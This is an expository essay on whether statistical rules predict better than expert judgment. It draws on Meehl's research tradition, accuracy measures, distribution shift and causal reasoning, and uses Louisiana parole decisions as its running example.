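# Do statistical models decide better than people? The claim, and the limits of learning from data without causal or empirical knowledge

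## What is being compared, and what grounding means

A parole board decides whether a prisoner may leave before the end of a sentence. Its members can read the file, question the prisoner and weigh what they have learned, or the state can add up a few recorded facts, such as age at first arrest and earlier convictions, and base the decision on the total. Researchers have compared these two methods since the 1920s, for parole and for other judgments, such as which patients will recover, which students will earn good grades and which firms will go bankrupt. The comparison matters more now that courts, hospitals and employers use computer models built from past records. It also raises the question of whether patterns in past records are enough to guide what people do next.

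Louisiana has used both a board's judgment and a risk-score cutoff in deciding parole. In 2021 its parole board heard Alonzo Allen, who was serving 40 years on drug charges and for carrying a gun. The state's risk score, TIGER, put him at moderate risk of reoffending. His warden praised his work against addiction, one board member asked whether the score might be wrong, and the board voted unanimously to release him. Calvin Alexander, aged 70 and nearly blind, had the same score and a similar criminal history. He had taken anger management classes and learned a trade. But a 2024 law allows hearings only for prisoners with a low-risk score, and two months before his hearing, officials wrote to say that he was no longer eligible. ProPublica reported both cases in 2025 and found that Allen had held a steady job and broken no parole terms in almost four years. His case can't show which method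 does better over thousands of cases, and nobody will learn what Alexander would have done if released early.

A statistical rule is a fixed procedure that turns recorded facts into a prediction. Its designer may have fitted it to past cases or chosen it without doing so. The psychologist Paul Meehl, whose 1954 book *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* set the terms of the debate, called such procedures "mechanical" or "actuarial". *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* (Grove and Meehl, 1996) describes an early example from the sociologist Ernest Burgess, who worked on parole in Illinois. He took 21 facts about each prisoner and, according to the paper, counted how many of them experts considered favourable. Expert judgment is a prediction or decision that a trained person reaches by weighing the facts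 informally. Meehl called this "clinical", whether or not the person worked in a clinic.

A learned model is any statistical rule whose parameters come from data. This includes regression equations and language models, which developers train mainly to predict text and then usually train further to answer questions and carry out tasks. It excludes Burgess's tally, which gave every factor the same weight instead of estimating the weights from data. Recht (2025), in *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making*, remarks that people called Meehl's actuarial methods machine learning a decade ago and call them AI today. The change of name makes it easy to miss how much the systems differ in size and inputs, but they all use regularities in past data to produce an output for a new case.

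### Gathering facts and combining them

TIGER and the old parole board used different facts and combined them differently. Most of the score's inputs come from the prisoner's past: the crimes, work history, age at first arrest, marijuana convictions and earlier parole revocations. The score includes nothing about what a person has done in prison to change. Tony Marabella, a former judge who sat on the board until 2024, told ProPublica that he had cared more about the disciplinary record, completed programmes and whether the warden or the victims supported release.

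Meehl's question concerns only the second difference, which is whether one way of combining a given set of facts predicts better than the other. Grove and Meehl insist on separating the kind of data from the way it is combined, because each kind can be combined either way. A psychologist who looks over a page of numerical test scores and forms an impression is using expert judgment. Wittman's 1941 scale for predicting how schizophrenic patients would respond to electroshock was a statistical rule, even though many of its 30 items were psychiatrists' impressions, including whether a patient's character was "anal" or "oral" in Freud's sense. The scale added each recorded impression into the total like any other fact.

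Recht restates the question so that it explicitly covers only cases with few possible outcomes and a fixed collection of data. Someone must still decide what data to collect, and a formula cannot use a fact that nobody entered.

Many studies have not kept to Meehl's condition that both sides see the same facts. In *Statistical Prediction versus Clinical Prediction*, Dawes, Faust and Meehl (1993) classified how the two sides' information can relate. In most studies, both sides had the same information, or the expert had everything the formula had and more. They found no study in which the formula had more information than the expert. Extra facts cannot explain why experts lose, but they may explain why experts win. When experts with extra facts win, the reason could be the facts or the experts' judgment, and the study alone is not enough to tell which.

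### Prediction and decision

A prediction of what will happen is not enough to make a decision. Choosing an action also requires knowing the effects of each available action and the value of each outcome. For example, TIGER's developers, at the state corrections department and Louisiana State University, meant the score to direct help, so that the prisoners at highest risk would get the most counselling, therapy and job training. The 2024 law uses the same score to refuse a hearing, and the score itself gives no reason to prefer one use over the other.

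The economists and computer scientists Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2015), in *Prediction Policy Problems*, put the distinction into a formula. Call the action X₀, the outcome Y and the payoff π, which depends on both. A small change in the action then changes the payoff by

dπ/dX₀ = ∂π/∂X₀ + (∂π/∂Y) × (∂Y/∂X₀)

The first term on the right is the action's direct payoff, which often depends on how Y turns out and so calls for a prediction. The last factor, ∂Y/∂X₀, is the action's causal effect on the outcome. Most choices require both prediction and causal knowledge, but each of the paper's two examples removes one term. Someone deciding whether to take an umbrella on a cloudy day needs to know only the chance of rain, since umbrellas don't affect the weather. In a drought, the decision to pay for a rain dance depends only on whether rain dances cause rain.

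Kleinberg and colleagues studied hip and knee replacement among older Americans, a decision that, like whether to carry an umbrella, depends mostly on prediction. Recovery takes months, so the operation does little good for a patient who will soon die of something else, and the task is mainly to predict death. Even here they had to account for causation, so they excluded deaths in the first month, which the surgery itself might have caused.

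Parole is closer to the middle. A board that cares only about crimes committed before the sentence would have ended can treat the choice much like the umbrella, because it needs to know how likely this person is to offend if released. A board that also cares about later years must ask whether early release under supervision makes a person more or less likely to offend than serving the full term would. When clinicians said they wanted to change behaviour and not merely predict it, Grove and Meehl answered that anyone who picks a treatment is already predicting what it will do. That is right, but it is a prediction about the effect of an action, which a table of past outcomes may not contain.

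### Observing and intervening

In the everyday example, air pressure drops, the mercury in a barometer falls, and a storm follows. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Probabilistic Causation* explains that the regular link between mercury and storm is spurious, because the falling pressure produces both. Air pressure is a confounder, a factor that influences both the apparent cause and the outcome, so that the two go together even if neither affects the other. Let X be the state of the mercury and Y a storm. P(Y | X = low) is the probability of a storm when someone sees low mercury, and it is high. If someone instead draws the mercury down with a pump, the probability of a storm is P(Y | do(X = low)), which is no higher than on any other day. The "do" is part of the account of causation that Pearl (2009) set out in *Causality*.

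The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) defines an intervention as setting a variable by a process that overrides its usual causes and leaves the rest of the system alone. Randomized trials are designed to do this. Education and health insurance ordinarily affect who takes a blood-pressure drug, but in a trial researchers use a coin flip to decide who takes it, which removes those influences.

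Louisiana's parole figures show how easily one quantity can be mistaken for the other. According to the corrections department's 2023 annual report, which ProPublica cited in a later article, 22.2% of people released on parole reoffended within five years, against 40.3% of those who served their full terms. That is, P(reoffends | X = parole) is 0.222 and P(reoffends | X = full term) is 0.403. The figures count against Governor Jeff Landry's claim that early release was sending people back to prison "again and again", at least as a description of parolees compared with everyone else. But they do not measure the effect of parole, because the board chose whom to release and presumably chose safer people, so some of the gap, perhaps all of it, reflects differences that existed before anyone left prison. Estimating P(reoffends | do(X = parole)) would require something like a lottery among eligible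 prisoners, or a good argument that some natural accident had worked like one.

### Two measures of accuracy

Comparisons between rules and experts need a way to keep score. One common choice, the Brier score, is the average squared gap between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower is better. Take three parolees:

- forecast 0.8, reoffends: (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04
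- forecast 0.3, does not: (0.3 − 0)² = 0.09
- forecast 0.6, does not: (0.6 − 0)² = 0.36

The average is 0.49 / 3, or about 0.16. Someone who answered 0.5 every time would get 0.25.

Suppose that a fraction q of some group reoffends and a forecaster gives everyone in it the same probability p. The average Brier score is q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p². As Recht notes, this is smallest when p equals q, so the forecaster does best by giving the true rate. If 40 people in 100 reoffend, the best single forecast is 0.4, which scores 0.24, but the forecaster still does not know which 40 will reoffend. If only 5 in 100 reoffend, the same method scores below 0.05, even though the forecaster knows no more about who will reoffend. Brier scores are therefore comparable only on the same cases, or on cases of similar difficulty.

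AUC, short for "area under the curve", measures ranking. It is the probability that a model gives a random positive case a higher score than a random negative one; 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Suppose that one parolee who reoffends had a score of 0.6, and three who do not had 0.2, 0.5 and 0.7:

- 0.6 against 0.2: right order
- 0.6 against 0.5: right order
- 0.6 against 0.7: wrong order

The scores rank two of the three pairs correctly, so the AUC is 0.67. Halving all four scores leaves their order and the AUC unchanged, but improves the Brier score from about 0.24 to 0.17, because the original forecasts averaged 0.5 in a group where only one person in four reoffended. A model can therefore rank people well and still give poor probabilities. An official with ten places on a treatment programme needs a good ranking, while a board that releases anyone below a 20% risk needs accurate probabilities.

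### When the cases change

Both measures describe performance on a particular set of cases. Distribution shift is a difference between the cases a model learned from and the cases people use it on, and it comes in three kinds.

The mix of cases can change while each type of case behaves as before. P(X) then changes but P(Y | X) stays the same, where X now stands for the recorded facts. For example, the director of Louisiana's parole board told ProPublica that after reforms in 2017 led to the release of many nonviolent prisoners, people convicted of violent and sex offences made up a larger share of those who remained. A rule that was accurate for each type of prisoner would remain accurate, though more of its predictions might now be for types with few past examples.

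The base rate can change instead. During flu season, a larger share of patients have flu, but flu causes the same symptoms, so P(Y) changes while P(X | Y) stays the same. A model fitted to summer data will give probabilities of flu that are too low. Its AUC will not change, because the scores of patients with and without flu overlap as much as before.

A change in the relation between facts and outcome, P(Y | X), is the most damaging. If police stopped arresting people for marijuana, the absence of a marijuana conviction would no longer mean what it meant in the older records, and a score that counted such convictions would make errors that adjusting the overall rate could not fix.

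Grove and Meehl were already answering clinicians who worried that a formula developed elsewhere might not fit their own patients. Liu, Raji and colleagues (2025) write in *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* that developers usually build such models for a different population, task or setting from the one where an institution uses them. They add that putting a prediction system into use amounts to a change of policy and can alter the outcomes it forecasts. For example, prisoners who learn that nothing they do will change their score have less reason to take the classes.

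### Two senses of grounding

Critics often say that learned models lack grounding, meaning a connection between what a model has learned and the world beyond records and text. One kind of grounding is causal knowledge, such as knowing that falling air pressure brings a storm and the falling mercury in a barometer does not. The other is contact with the things the data describe, as when a doctor examines the patient whose chart a formula summarizes.

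A person can have causal knowledge without first-hand experience, or the reverse. A pharmacology student who has read the trials knows that a drug lowers blood pressure but may never have met a patient. An experienced nurse may sense that a patient is about to get worse without knowing why.

Contact can improve predictions. Dawes and colleagues discuss a 1989 study in which a critical care specialist, who had taken the patient's history and done a physical examination, predicted better than a scoring system called APACHE-II. They suspected that the examination had turned up useful facts that the score lacked but a better score could include. Its successor, APACHE-III, later predicted survival in intensive care better than such doctors did. This fits the view that contact is mainly a way to gather data. It does not rule out that some of what a doctor notices is hard to write down, and it has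 no bearing on causal knowledge, because predicting who will survive is different from knowing which treatment would save them.

### Four positions

Meehl and his successors argue that a statistical rule using the same recorded facts predicts at least as well as a trained expert, and that institutions should generally rely on it. Defenders of expert judgment argue that trained people notice things the record omits and recognize cases that do not fit the rule, so they should keep the authority to decide. A third group, drawing on Pearl's work, argues that records of what happened are not enough to predict what would happen if someone acted differently. Others argue that learned systems can acquire this causal knowledge from experiments, from the results of their own actions, or from text where people have already described it.

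## The case for statistical rules over expert judgment

In his 1954 book, Meehl gathered about 20 studies in which trained people and statistical rules predicted the same outcomes. According to Grove and Meehl, the rule did at least as well as the people in every study. By Meehl's count in 1986, the number of such comparisons had grown to some 90, on matters from football games to liver disease, and hardly half a dozen favored the expert even weakly. Dawes and colleagues quote him as writing that it was "time to draw a practical conclusion".

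In *50 Years of Successful Predictive Modeling Should Be Enough*, the philosophers of science Bishop and Trout (2002) state the finding as a "Golden Rule of Predictive Modeling": given the same evidence, statistical rules predict at least as reliably as human experts, and typically more reliably. Grove and Meehl add that a tie should favor the rule, because a rule generally costs less. An institution that repeatedly makes the same kind of prediction should therefore use a rule to combine the facts.

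Supporters of statistical rules still see many uses for experts. Dawes and colleagues want experts to suggest facts that a rule lacks, so that someone can test whether adding them improves the rule. Recht points out that Meehl never proposed eliminating clinicians and thought them indispensable for open-ended questions.

The claim is only that rules predict better than experts, and a rule can do that while still being wrong about many people. Many of the studies measure success by correlation, which is 0 when forecasts and outcomes have no straight-line relation and 1 when they line up perfectly. Dawes and colleagues say that in most of this research even the best statistical models reach only 0.3 or 0.4.

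### Some of the comparisons

Burgess's tally of 21 facts about each prisoner, from 1928, is the earliest such comparison that Grove and Meehl know of. Of the 68 men with at least 16 facts in their favour, one committed another crime. Of the 25 men with fewer than five, 19 did. Recht reports how the tally compared with two prison psychiatrists when Burgess predicted success for anyone with ten or more favourable facts:

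| | Correct when predicting success | Correct when predicting failure |
|---|---|---|
| First psychiatrist | 85% | 30% |
| Second psychiatrist | 80% | 51% |
| Burgess's tally | 86% | 51% |

The tally predicted success only slightly better than the first psychiatrist and predicted failure only as well as the second, but neither psychiatrist matched it on both. It also gave a prediction for every man, while the psychiatrists often answered "uncertain." If those were the hardest cases, the psychiatrists' percentages overstate how accurate they would have been across all the men.

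Recht says the same study covered 1,000 parolees, as Meehl's book did. Grove and Meehl say it covered 3,000 and call the smaller number a slip, since 1,000 cases came from each of three prisons. They report that three psychiatrists predicted success slightly more accurately than the tally but were much worse at predicting failure. In both accounts, the simple tally roughly matched the psychiatrists on success and did at least as well on failure.

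In 1943 the psychologist Theodore Sarbin compared counsellors' forecasts of first-year college grades with those of an equation that used only an aptitude score and the high school record. The counsellors had both of those, plus an interviewer's notes, tests of interests and personality, an eight-page form about the student's home and hobbies, and an interview of their own. Despite this extra information, they only matched the equation for women and did worse for men, where the equation accounted for 8 percentage points more of the variation in grades.

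Wittman's scale for electroshock patients added up psychiatrists' own impressions, yet it predicted improvement far more accurately than the psychiatrists did. According to the figures that Grove and Meehl reproduce, the scale placed about 81% of the 343 patients in the right category of improvement, and the psychiatrists about 45%. The staff later met to decide how much each patient had improved. Grove and Meehl suspect that the staff's earlier forecasts influenced those decisions, which would have raised the psychiatrists' score.

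Hillel Einhorn's 1972 study of Hodgkin's disease, then a fatal cancer, helps to show that experts lose accuracy when they combine their observations. Pathologists rated biopsy slides on nine features and then for overall severity. The overall ratings had almost no relation to how long the patients lived. A formula that combined the nine separate ratings had a modest but real relation to survival, which suggests that the pathologists had seen things that mattered but lost much of that information in their overall ratings.

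Dawes and colleagues also describe a 1982 study of parole in Pennsylvania by J. S. Carroll and others. Between October 1977 and May 1978, interviewers rated 1,035 prisoners on their prospects under supervision and their risk of future crime. The parole board reached a final decision in 743 cases and followed the interviewer's recommendation in all but one. About a quarter of the people it released failed on parole within a year, for reasons ranging from technical violations to new crimes. None of the interviewers' ratings had a correlation above 0.06 with these failures, while a formula that used the type of offence, the number of convictions and recent violations of prison rules had a correlation of 0.22. Among parolees convicted of new offences, the interviewers' rating of "assaultive potential" correlated at 0.27 with the seriousness of the crime, compared with 0.45 for a yes-or-no record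 of past heroin use.

Because the study followed only released prisoners, it would understate the interviewers' accuracy if they had correctly kept the most dangerous people in prison. This problem is much more serious in studies of bail. Dawes and colleagues reply that nobody has produced data to support this objection, and that critics need a new explanation for each study. The board also granted parole in almost 85% of its decisions, so the interviewers had not screened out many people.

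### How large the advantage is

Grove, Zald and colleagues (2000) conducted the main survey of this research, *Clinical versus mechanical prediction*. They collected 136 studies of health and human behaviour, which contained 617 comparisons. They excluded studies in which the two methods made predictions about different people, because one method might have had easier cases. When a study contained several comparisons, they used the median difference as its result so that each study counted only once.

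Grove and Meehl, who summarized the survey before its full publication, counted 64 studies (47%) that favoured the rule, 64 rough ties (47%) and 8 studies (6%) that favoured the clinician. They called a result a tie if the gap was smaller than the gap between 50% and 60% correct, so some ties may include differences of several points. Recht gives 46% for studies that favoured the rule and 48% for ties, and puts the threshold at about five points. According to the survey's abstract, rules were substantially better in 33% to 47% of studies, depending on the analysis, and about 10% more accurate on average.

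Grove and Meehl had hoped to find areas in which clinicians reliably did better, but the eight studies had nothing obvious in common. The clinicians' experience and training made little or no difference. Clinicians often had more information than the rule, so Grove and Meehl attributed the eight results to that advantage and to chance.

*The Meta-Analysis of Clinical Judgment Project* (Ægisdóttir, White and colleagues, 2006) looked only at predictions by mental health practitioners. It drew 92 results from 67 studies and found "somewhat greater accuracy" for statistical methods. In its strictest set of 48 results, according to Recht, 52% favoured the rule, 38% were about even and 10% favoured the clinician. The average gain was 13%. Palo Alto University's *What Do Recent Meta-Analyses Reveal About the Comparison of Structured Professional Judgment* reports a gain of 17% for predictions of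 violent or criminal behaviour.

Both surveys therefore find that rules do better overall, though clinicians win 6% of the time in one and 10% in the other. The average gains from using rules are similar and fairly small. If 10% and 13% are relative gains, a rule would be right about 66 to 68 people in 100 where an expert is right about 60. That gain matters when a state makes thousands of such decisions, though few people would notice it in a single office.

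Hiring shows a larger gap. Kuncel, Klieger and colleagues (2013), in *Mechanical Versus Clinical Data Combination in Selection and Admissions Decisions*, combined 17 studies in which experts and formulas used the same information about applicants, or the experts had more. The table gives average correlations with what happened later:

| Outcome | Experts | Formula, with well-established weights | Formula, with weights taken from one earlier sample |
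|---|---|---|---|
| Job performance | 0.28 | 0.44 | 0.40 |
| Advancement at work | 0.36 | 0.42 | 0.36 |
| Performance in job training | 0.16 | 0.31 | 0.31 |
| Grades | 0.48 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| Other academic results | 0.46 | 0.47 | 0.46 |

The last two columns differ because a formula fitted to one set of applicants partly fits chance patterns in that set, so it predicts less well for the next. An employer who fits the weights once and never revises them should expect results something like those in the last column, where the formula has no advantage for advancement or for academic results other than grades. An employer who keeps refining the weights can approach the results in the middle column.

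For job performance, Kuncel and colleagues describe the formula's correlation of 0.44, against the experts' 0.28, as an improvement of more than 50%. Squaring the correlations shows that the formula accounts for 19% of the differences between workers and the experts for 8%. Both shares are small, but the formula's is more than twice as large. The evidence is thin for other academic results, where the experts' figure comes from three studies with only 161 students in total. In one of those studies, with 38 students, the faculty's ratings had a correlation of 0.74, against 0.54 for the formula.

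Reviewers in two fields are more cautious. Viljoen, who led a review of nine earlier reviews on predicting violence and other offending, began by objecting that the quality of the evidence for risk tools over unaided judgment was unclear. On medical diagnosis, *A Systematic Review of Studies Comparing Diagnostic Clinical Prediction Rules* (2015) attributes the differences between rules and doctors mainly to their different thresholds. A doctor who sends more patients for tests will miss fewer cases and raise more false alarms than a rule with a higher threshold, and which is better depends on the harm each kind of error does. Some wins on either side may therefore reflect a different trade-off between errors rather than a difference in skill.

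### Noise and the model of the judge

An expert who reads the same file twice, a few months apart, may give two different answers. In their 2021 book *Noise*, Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein use the word "noise" for unwanted variation, both within one expert's judgments and between experts who ought to agree. A fixed rule always gives the same answer to the same facts, and they argue that much of its advantage comes from this consistency alone.

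Psychologists measure the cost of inconsistency with the lens model, which Egon Brunswik devised in the 1950s. The judge, in this picture, looks at a future outcome through a set of recorded facts. A researcher fits two formulas to those facts. One predicts the outcome as well as a weighted sum can. The other predicts the judge's own judgments, and so describes how the judge usually weighs the facts. Three correlations then matter:

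- agreement (G): between the predictions of the two formulas
- predictability (Rₑ): between the best formula's predictions and the outcome
- consistency (Rₛ): between the judge's actual judgments and those that the judge's formula gives

If the judge's departures from the usual weights contain no useful information, the judge's validity, meaning the correlation between judgments and outcomes, is the product of the three. Take a judge with an agreement of 0.8, in a field where predictability is 0.5, whose consistency is 0.75:

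validity of the judge = 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.75 = 0.30

Now put the judge's formula in place of the judge. It applies the same weights every time, so consistency rises to 1:

validity of the judge's formula = 0.8 × 0.5 × 1 = 0.40

The judge's formula uses no information that the judge lacked, yet it predicts better. The best formula would reach 0.50, so half of the judge's shortfall comes from inconsistency and half from giving the facts the wrong weights. The judge's formula removes only the inconsistency. If the judge habitually gives too much weight to a confident manner, the formula will too.

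Departures from the usual weights can also help, since a judge may have a good reason to treat one case differently. The full equation has a second term for this:

validity = G × Rₑ × Rₛ + C × √(1 − Rₑ²) × √(1 − Rₛ²)

C is the correlation between the judge's departures and the part of the outcome that the best formula does not predict. With the numbers above, the product of the two square roots is about 0.57. The judge needs another 0.10 to match the formula, so C would have to be about 0.17. Kuncel and colleagues, citing a 2008 meta-analysis of lens-model studies, say that C is typically zero or very small.

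In *Man Versus Model of Man*, Goldberg (1970) worked out when a formula fitted to a judge's own judgments should beat the judge. He tested this with 29 clinical psychologists who had tried to tell psychotic from neurotic patients by their scores on the MMPI, a long personality questionnaire. The formulas were generally more accurate than the psychologists they described. The psychologists' judgments did contain some valid information that a weighted sum of the scores missed, but most of the psychologists lost more accuracy through inconsistency than they gained from that information. In a later meta-analysis of such studies, Kaufmann, Reips and Wittmann found that correcting for measurement error makes the formulas look even more successful.

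Fitting a formula to a judge's decisions is also practical because an organization can do it without any record of how the cases turned out.

### Why rough weights are often good enough

Some rules use carefully fitted weights. Bishop and Trout describe one that predicts the auction price of mature red Bordeaux from facts such as the age of the vintage and the weather in the region, and it accounts for 83% of the variation in price. Dawes (1979), in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, calls a formula "proper" when its weights are the ones that predict best, as in regression, and "improper" when its weights come from elsewhere, perhaps from intuition or a model of a judge. He found, surprisingly, that improper formulas also tend to predict better than experts. Giving every fact the same weight, or even drawing the weights at random, is often enough, as long as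 each fact counts in the right direction.

For example, suppose the best weighted sum for predicting parole failure gives earlier convictions twice the weight of prison rule violations, with both measured on the same scale. Suppose also that the two facts have a correlation of 0.5 with each other, and that this sum has a correlation of 0.40 with failure. Any other weighted sum of the two facts will then have a correlation with failure equal to 0.40 times its correlation with the best sum.

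| Weights (convictions, violations) | Correlation with the best formula | Correlation with failure |
|---|---|---|
| 2, 1 (the best) | 1.00 | 0.40 |
| 1, 1 | 0.98 | 0.39 |
| 1, 3 | 0.89 | 0.36 |
| 1, −1 | 0.19 | 0.08 |

Weighting the facts equally barely lowers the formula's validity. Even badly misjudging which fact matters more lowers it by only a tenth, but counting rule violations in a prisoner's favour ruins the formula.

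Bishop and Trout call this insensitivity the "flat maximum principle". They say it holds when even the best rule is not very reliable and the useful facts overlap, as they usually do in predictions about people. Past arrests and prison violations, for instance, may both partly reflect poor impulse control, so shifting weight from one to the other changes little. This explains how Burgess could do so well by counting. It also means that the experts' wrong weights cannot fully explain why they do worse, since someone who weighed the facts wrongly but consistently would often do nearly as well as the best formula.

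Fitted weights sometimes do better than equal weights, however. Grove and Meehl found that fitted weights did best across the 136 studies and that simple unweighted sums did less well. An institution with thousands of past cases can estimate the weights reliably and should use them. Equal weights are safer when there are only a few dozen cases, because fitted weights may then reflect chance patterns. Kuncel and colleagues make the same point about small employers, who can take their weights from published research or from the averaged opinions of several experts.

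### Should experts be able to overrule the formula?

Dawes and colleagues say that experts who were shown a rule's answer and allowed to change it did worse than the rule alone, though they admit that researchers have studied this in only a small number of settings. They describe a 1986 experiment in which Hal Arkes, Dawes and Caryn Christensen asked people to pick past winners of baseball's "Most Valuable Player" award, and told them, truthfully, that in 70% of cases the award had gone to the candidate whose team finished higher. People who knew little about baseball did better than people who knew a lot, apparently because they relied on the rule more often. On average, both groups got fewer right than they would have by always following the rule. Goldberg had found much the same with psychologists and a simple rule for reading the MMPI.

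Experts are sometimes right to override a statistical rule, as when it predicts that a man will make his weekly trip to the cinema but he has just broken his leg. Bishop and Trout worry that experts see such exceptions far more often than they occur. They trace this to overconfidence, and cite an experiment in which people named the most common cause of death and gave the odds that they were right. Those who put the odds at 100 to 1 were right only 73% of the time. They also cite research in which admissions and hiring officers made less accurate predictions about applicants after unstructured interviews than they would have without them. Experts seldom find out about such mistakes. Clinical psychologists, for example, rarely check how former patients are doing years later.

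Dawes applied the argument to his own department at the University of Oregon. He had studied applications to graduate psychology there and found that a cutoff based on grades and test scores could have removed 55% of the applicants whom the admissions committee went on to reject, without losing anyone it accepted. The next year he told his colleagues that they would see only applicants above the cutoff, but he secretly included everyone below it who seemed to have some special strength. None of his colleagues noticed, and none rated any of those applicants highly enough for a real chance of admission. For each one, somebody above the cutoff had a comparable strength. The test shows that the cutoff reproduced the committee's choices with less work, but not whether those choices were good, because nobody saw how the rejected applicants would have done in the program.

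### Recht's derivation

Recht argues that, under Meehl's conditions, the result nearly follows from how researchers score forecasts. Suppose a method forecasts an event for each of N people. For each person, it uses the recorded facts, x, to produce a forecast, p. The outcome, y, is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. A scoring function, S(p, y), measures how good each forecast was, and the method's overall score is the average over all N people.

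Now sort the people into groups whose recorded facts are identical. Since the method sees nothing else, it should give everybody in a group the same forecast. Let nₓ be the number of people in a group and qₓ the fraction of them for whom the event happens. The average score over all N people is then

average score = Σ (nₓ / N) × [qₓ × S(p, 1) + (1 − qₓ) × S(p, 0)]

where the sum runs over the groups. Each group's forecast appears only inside its own bracket, so the method can choose the best forecast for each group separately. The only thing the bracket contains about the people is qₓ, the rate at which the event happens among them. So the best forecast depends on nothing but that rate and the scoring function. If the score counts right and wrong answers, the best forecast is whichever outcome is more common in the group. If it is the Brier score, the best forecast is the rate itself.

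For the Brier score the bracket simplifies to

q(1 − q) + (p − q)²

The first part is uncertainty that no forecast based on these facts can remove. The second is the penalty for missing the group's rate.

Suppose 100 prisoners have files that look the same, and 30 of them will reoffend if released. Forecasting 0.3 for all of them scores 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21. A board member talks to them and forecasts 0.1 for the 50 who seem safe to her and 0.5 for the 50 who seem dangerous. If her impressions have nothing to do with who reoffends, the true rate is 0.3 in both groups. Each forecast is then off by 0.2, which adds 0.2² = 0.04 and brings her score to 0.25. If her impressions are right, 5 of the first group and 25 of the second reoffend. The groups score 0.09 and 0.25, for an average of 0.17.

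So her insight improves her score if it is real and worsens it if it is not, and the only way to find out is to count outcomes. If it is real, someone can write "seems safe" or "seems dangerous" in the file, and a rule that uses the note will also score 0.17. Noise also worsens the score. An expert whose forecasts for these prisoners vary between 0.2 and 0.4 from day to day, for no good reason, scores 0.22, while a steady 0.3 would have scored 0.21.

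The derivation shows what the best forecast is once all the outcomes are known. Beforehand, we can only estimate the rates from past records. Burgess's 21 facts, each scored as 0 or 1, allow more than two million combinations, so with 3,000 parolees nearly all of the groups would be empty. A working rule therefore has to use the records of people who are similar but not identical, which Burgess did by adding up the facts. The derivation alone does not rule out that an expert could do this better than a formula, but the comparisons show that experts usually do not.

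### What the result depends on

The argument applies only to questions with a few possible outcomes, so that someone can count how often each one happens. It covers whether a person will break parole, but not what would help that person build a life outside prison, unless someone first reduces that question to a list of options.

It also needs both sides to have the same facts, in a form that a machine can read. The range of usable facts has grown greatly since 1954, and language models can now process detailed medical records.

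The future must also resemble the past, because the rule uses old rates to estimate new ones. If both sides know that a rate is about to change, the rule can account for it. If outcomes change in a way nobody foresaw, Recht says, the expert and the rule are equally unable to predict them. He adds that real rules go out of date quickly, and that some medical risk scores stay in use unchanged for decades.

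Finally, everyone has to accept the average as the measure of success. Recht thinks this condition decides the contest, an effect he calls "metrical determinism". By this he means that once people agree on how to score decisions, the score determines the best way to make them, and a score made of averages favours a method built from averages. He calls the game "rigged" in this sense, although he accepts the evidence and thinks rules are useful for the narrow questions they suit. He objects to turning every decision into such a question. A family doctor or a trial judge may weigh benefits that no score includes, and people care more about their own case than about the average. Recht would therefore leave some decisions to the discretion of doctors and judges.

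Meehl argues in the last paragraph of his book that when a clinician says this patient is different, or that he feels surer this time, researchers can count how often he has been right when he said so before. If he still does worse than the table, they should ignore him. This is a good reply to a parole board member who claims to forecast better than the rule, but it doesn't apply to one who votes to release a dying prisoner out of mercy, because her vote does not depend on a forecast.

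## The case for keeping expert judgment

Defenders of expert judgment can accept the results of all these comparisons and still want a trained person to make the final decision. The studies mostly cover familiar kinds of cases, with recorded facts and one agreed measure of success. In practice, an expert may learn something that nobody recorded, face a case unlike any in the data, or care about an aim that the measure leaves out.

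### The broken leg

Meehl himself gives the example of a man who breaks his leg before his weekly trip to the cinema. A statistical rule gives him a 90% chance of going that Friday, and it has no variable for broken legs. Adding one would be difficult, because too few of the past Fridays in the data would include a broken leg for anyone to estimate how much weight to give it.

Meehl's reply was to count how often experts are right when they override the rule. If only two outcomes are possible, an override is right exactly when the rule is wrong, so experts improve on the rule only if more than half of their overrides are right.

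A hypothetical rule predicts 700 of 1,000 parole outcomes correctly. Five of its errors are broken-leg cases, such as a prisoner whom a stroke has left unable to walk. A board member who overrides the rule in only those five cases raises the total to 705. But if she also overrides it in 50 ordinary cases because of her impression of the prisoner, and the rule is right in 70% of those, she corrects 15 errors and adds 35. The total falls to 685, which is worse than the rule alone, even though she was right in all five broken-leg cases.

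Counting how often overrides are right is less useful when exceptions are rare. An expert who overrides the rule 20 times in five years and is right 13 times has a good-looking record of 65%, but someone with a 50% chance of being right each time would get at least 13 right about 13% of the time. An agency can pool the overrides of all its staff, and 130 right out of 200 would be very unlikely to happen by luck. But the pooled figure combines reasons as different as a stroke, a job offer and a firm handshake, so it doesn't show which reasons are excellent and which are worthless. The agency could count each kind of reason separately, but not if every exception really is different.

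Meehl's reply is therefore a strong argument against an expert's general habit of overriding the rule, but a weak one against a single override. We trust the broken leg because we know how people get to a cinema and how a broken leg stops them, not because we have a record of earlier broken legs. Experts who say only that a prisoner seems different need a track record, but those who can name a specific fact and explain how it changes the outcome have a case without one.

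### When intuition deserves trust

Experts sometimes make good judgments that they can't explain. In the early 1990s, researchers studied nurses who could tell that a premature or sick newborn had a dangerous infection before blood tests came back positive. The nurses could not at first say how they knew. By taking them through particular incidents, the researchers identified a range of signs. Some had not yet appeared in the medical literature, and a few were the opposite of the signs in adults.

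*Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), by Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein, uses this case to work out when such intuitions deserve trust. The two had come to the question from opposite sides. As a young psychologist in the Israeli army, Kahneman had felt sure he could tell which candidates would make good officers, then learned from the training school that his assessments predicted almost nothing. Klein had studied fire commanders who made good decisions in seconds. They expected to disagree but mostly agreed.

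Both accept the economist and psychologist Herbert Simon's view that intuition is recognition. Something in the situation matches a pattern in the expert's memory, much as a child recognizes a dog without being able to define one. This can work only if the environment is regular enough to contain reliable cues and the expert has had enough practice, with quick and clear feedback, to learn them.

A building that is about to collapse usually gives a fire commander some warning, and the commander soon finds out whether a judgment about it was right. The commanders in Klein's studies had more than a decade of experience with real and imagined fires, and they rarely compared options. They thought of one plausible plan, ran through it in their heads, and changed or dropped it if they saw a problem.

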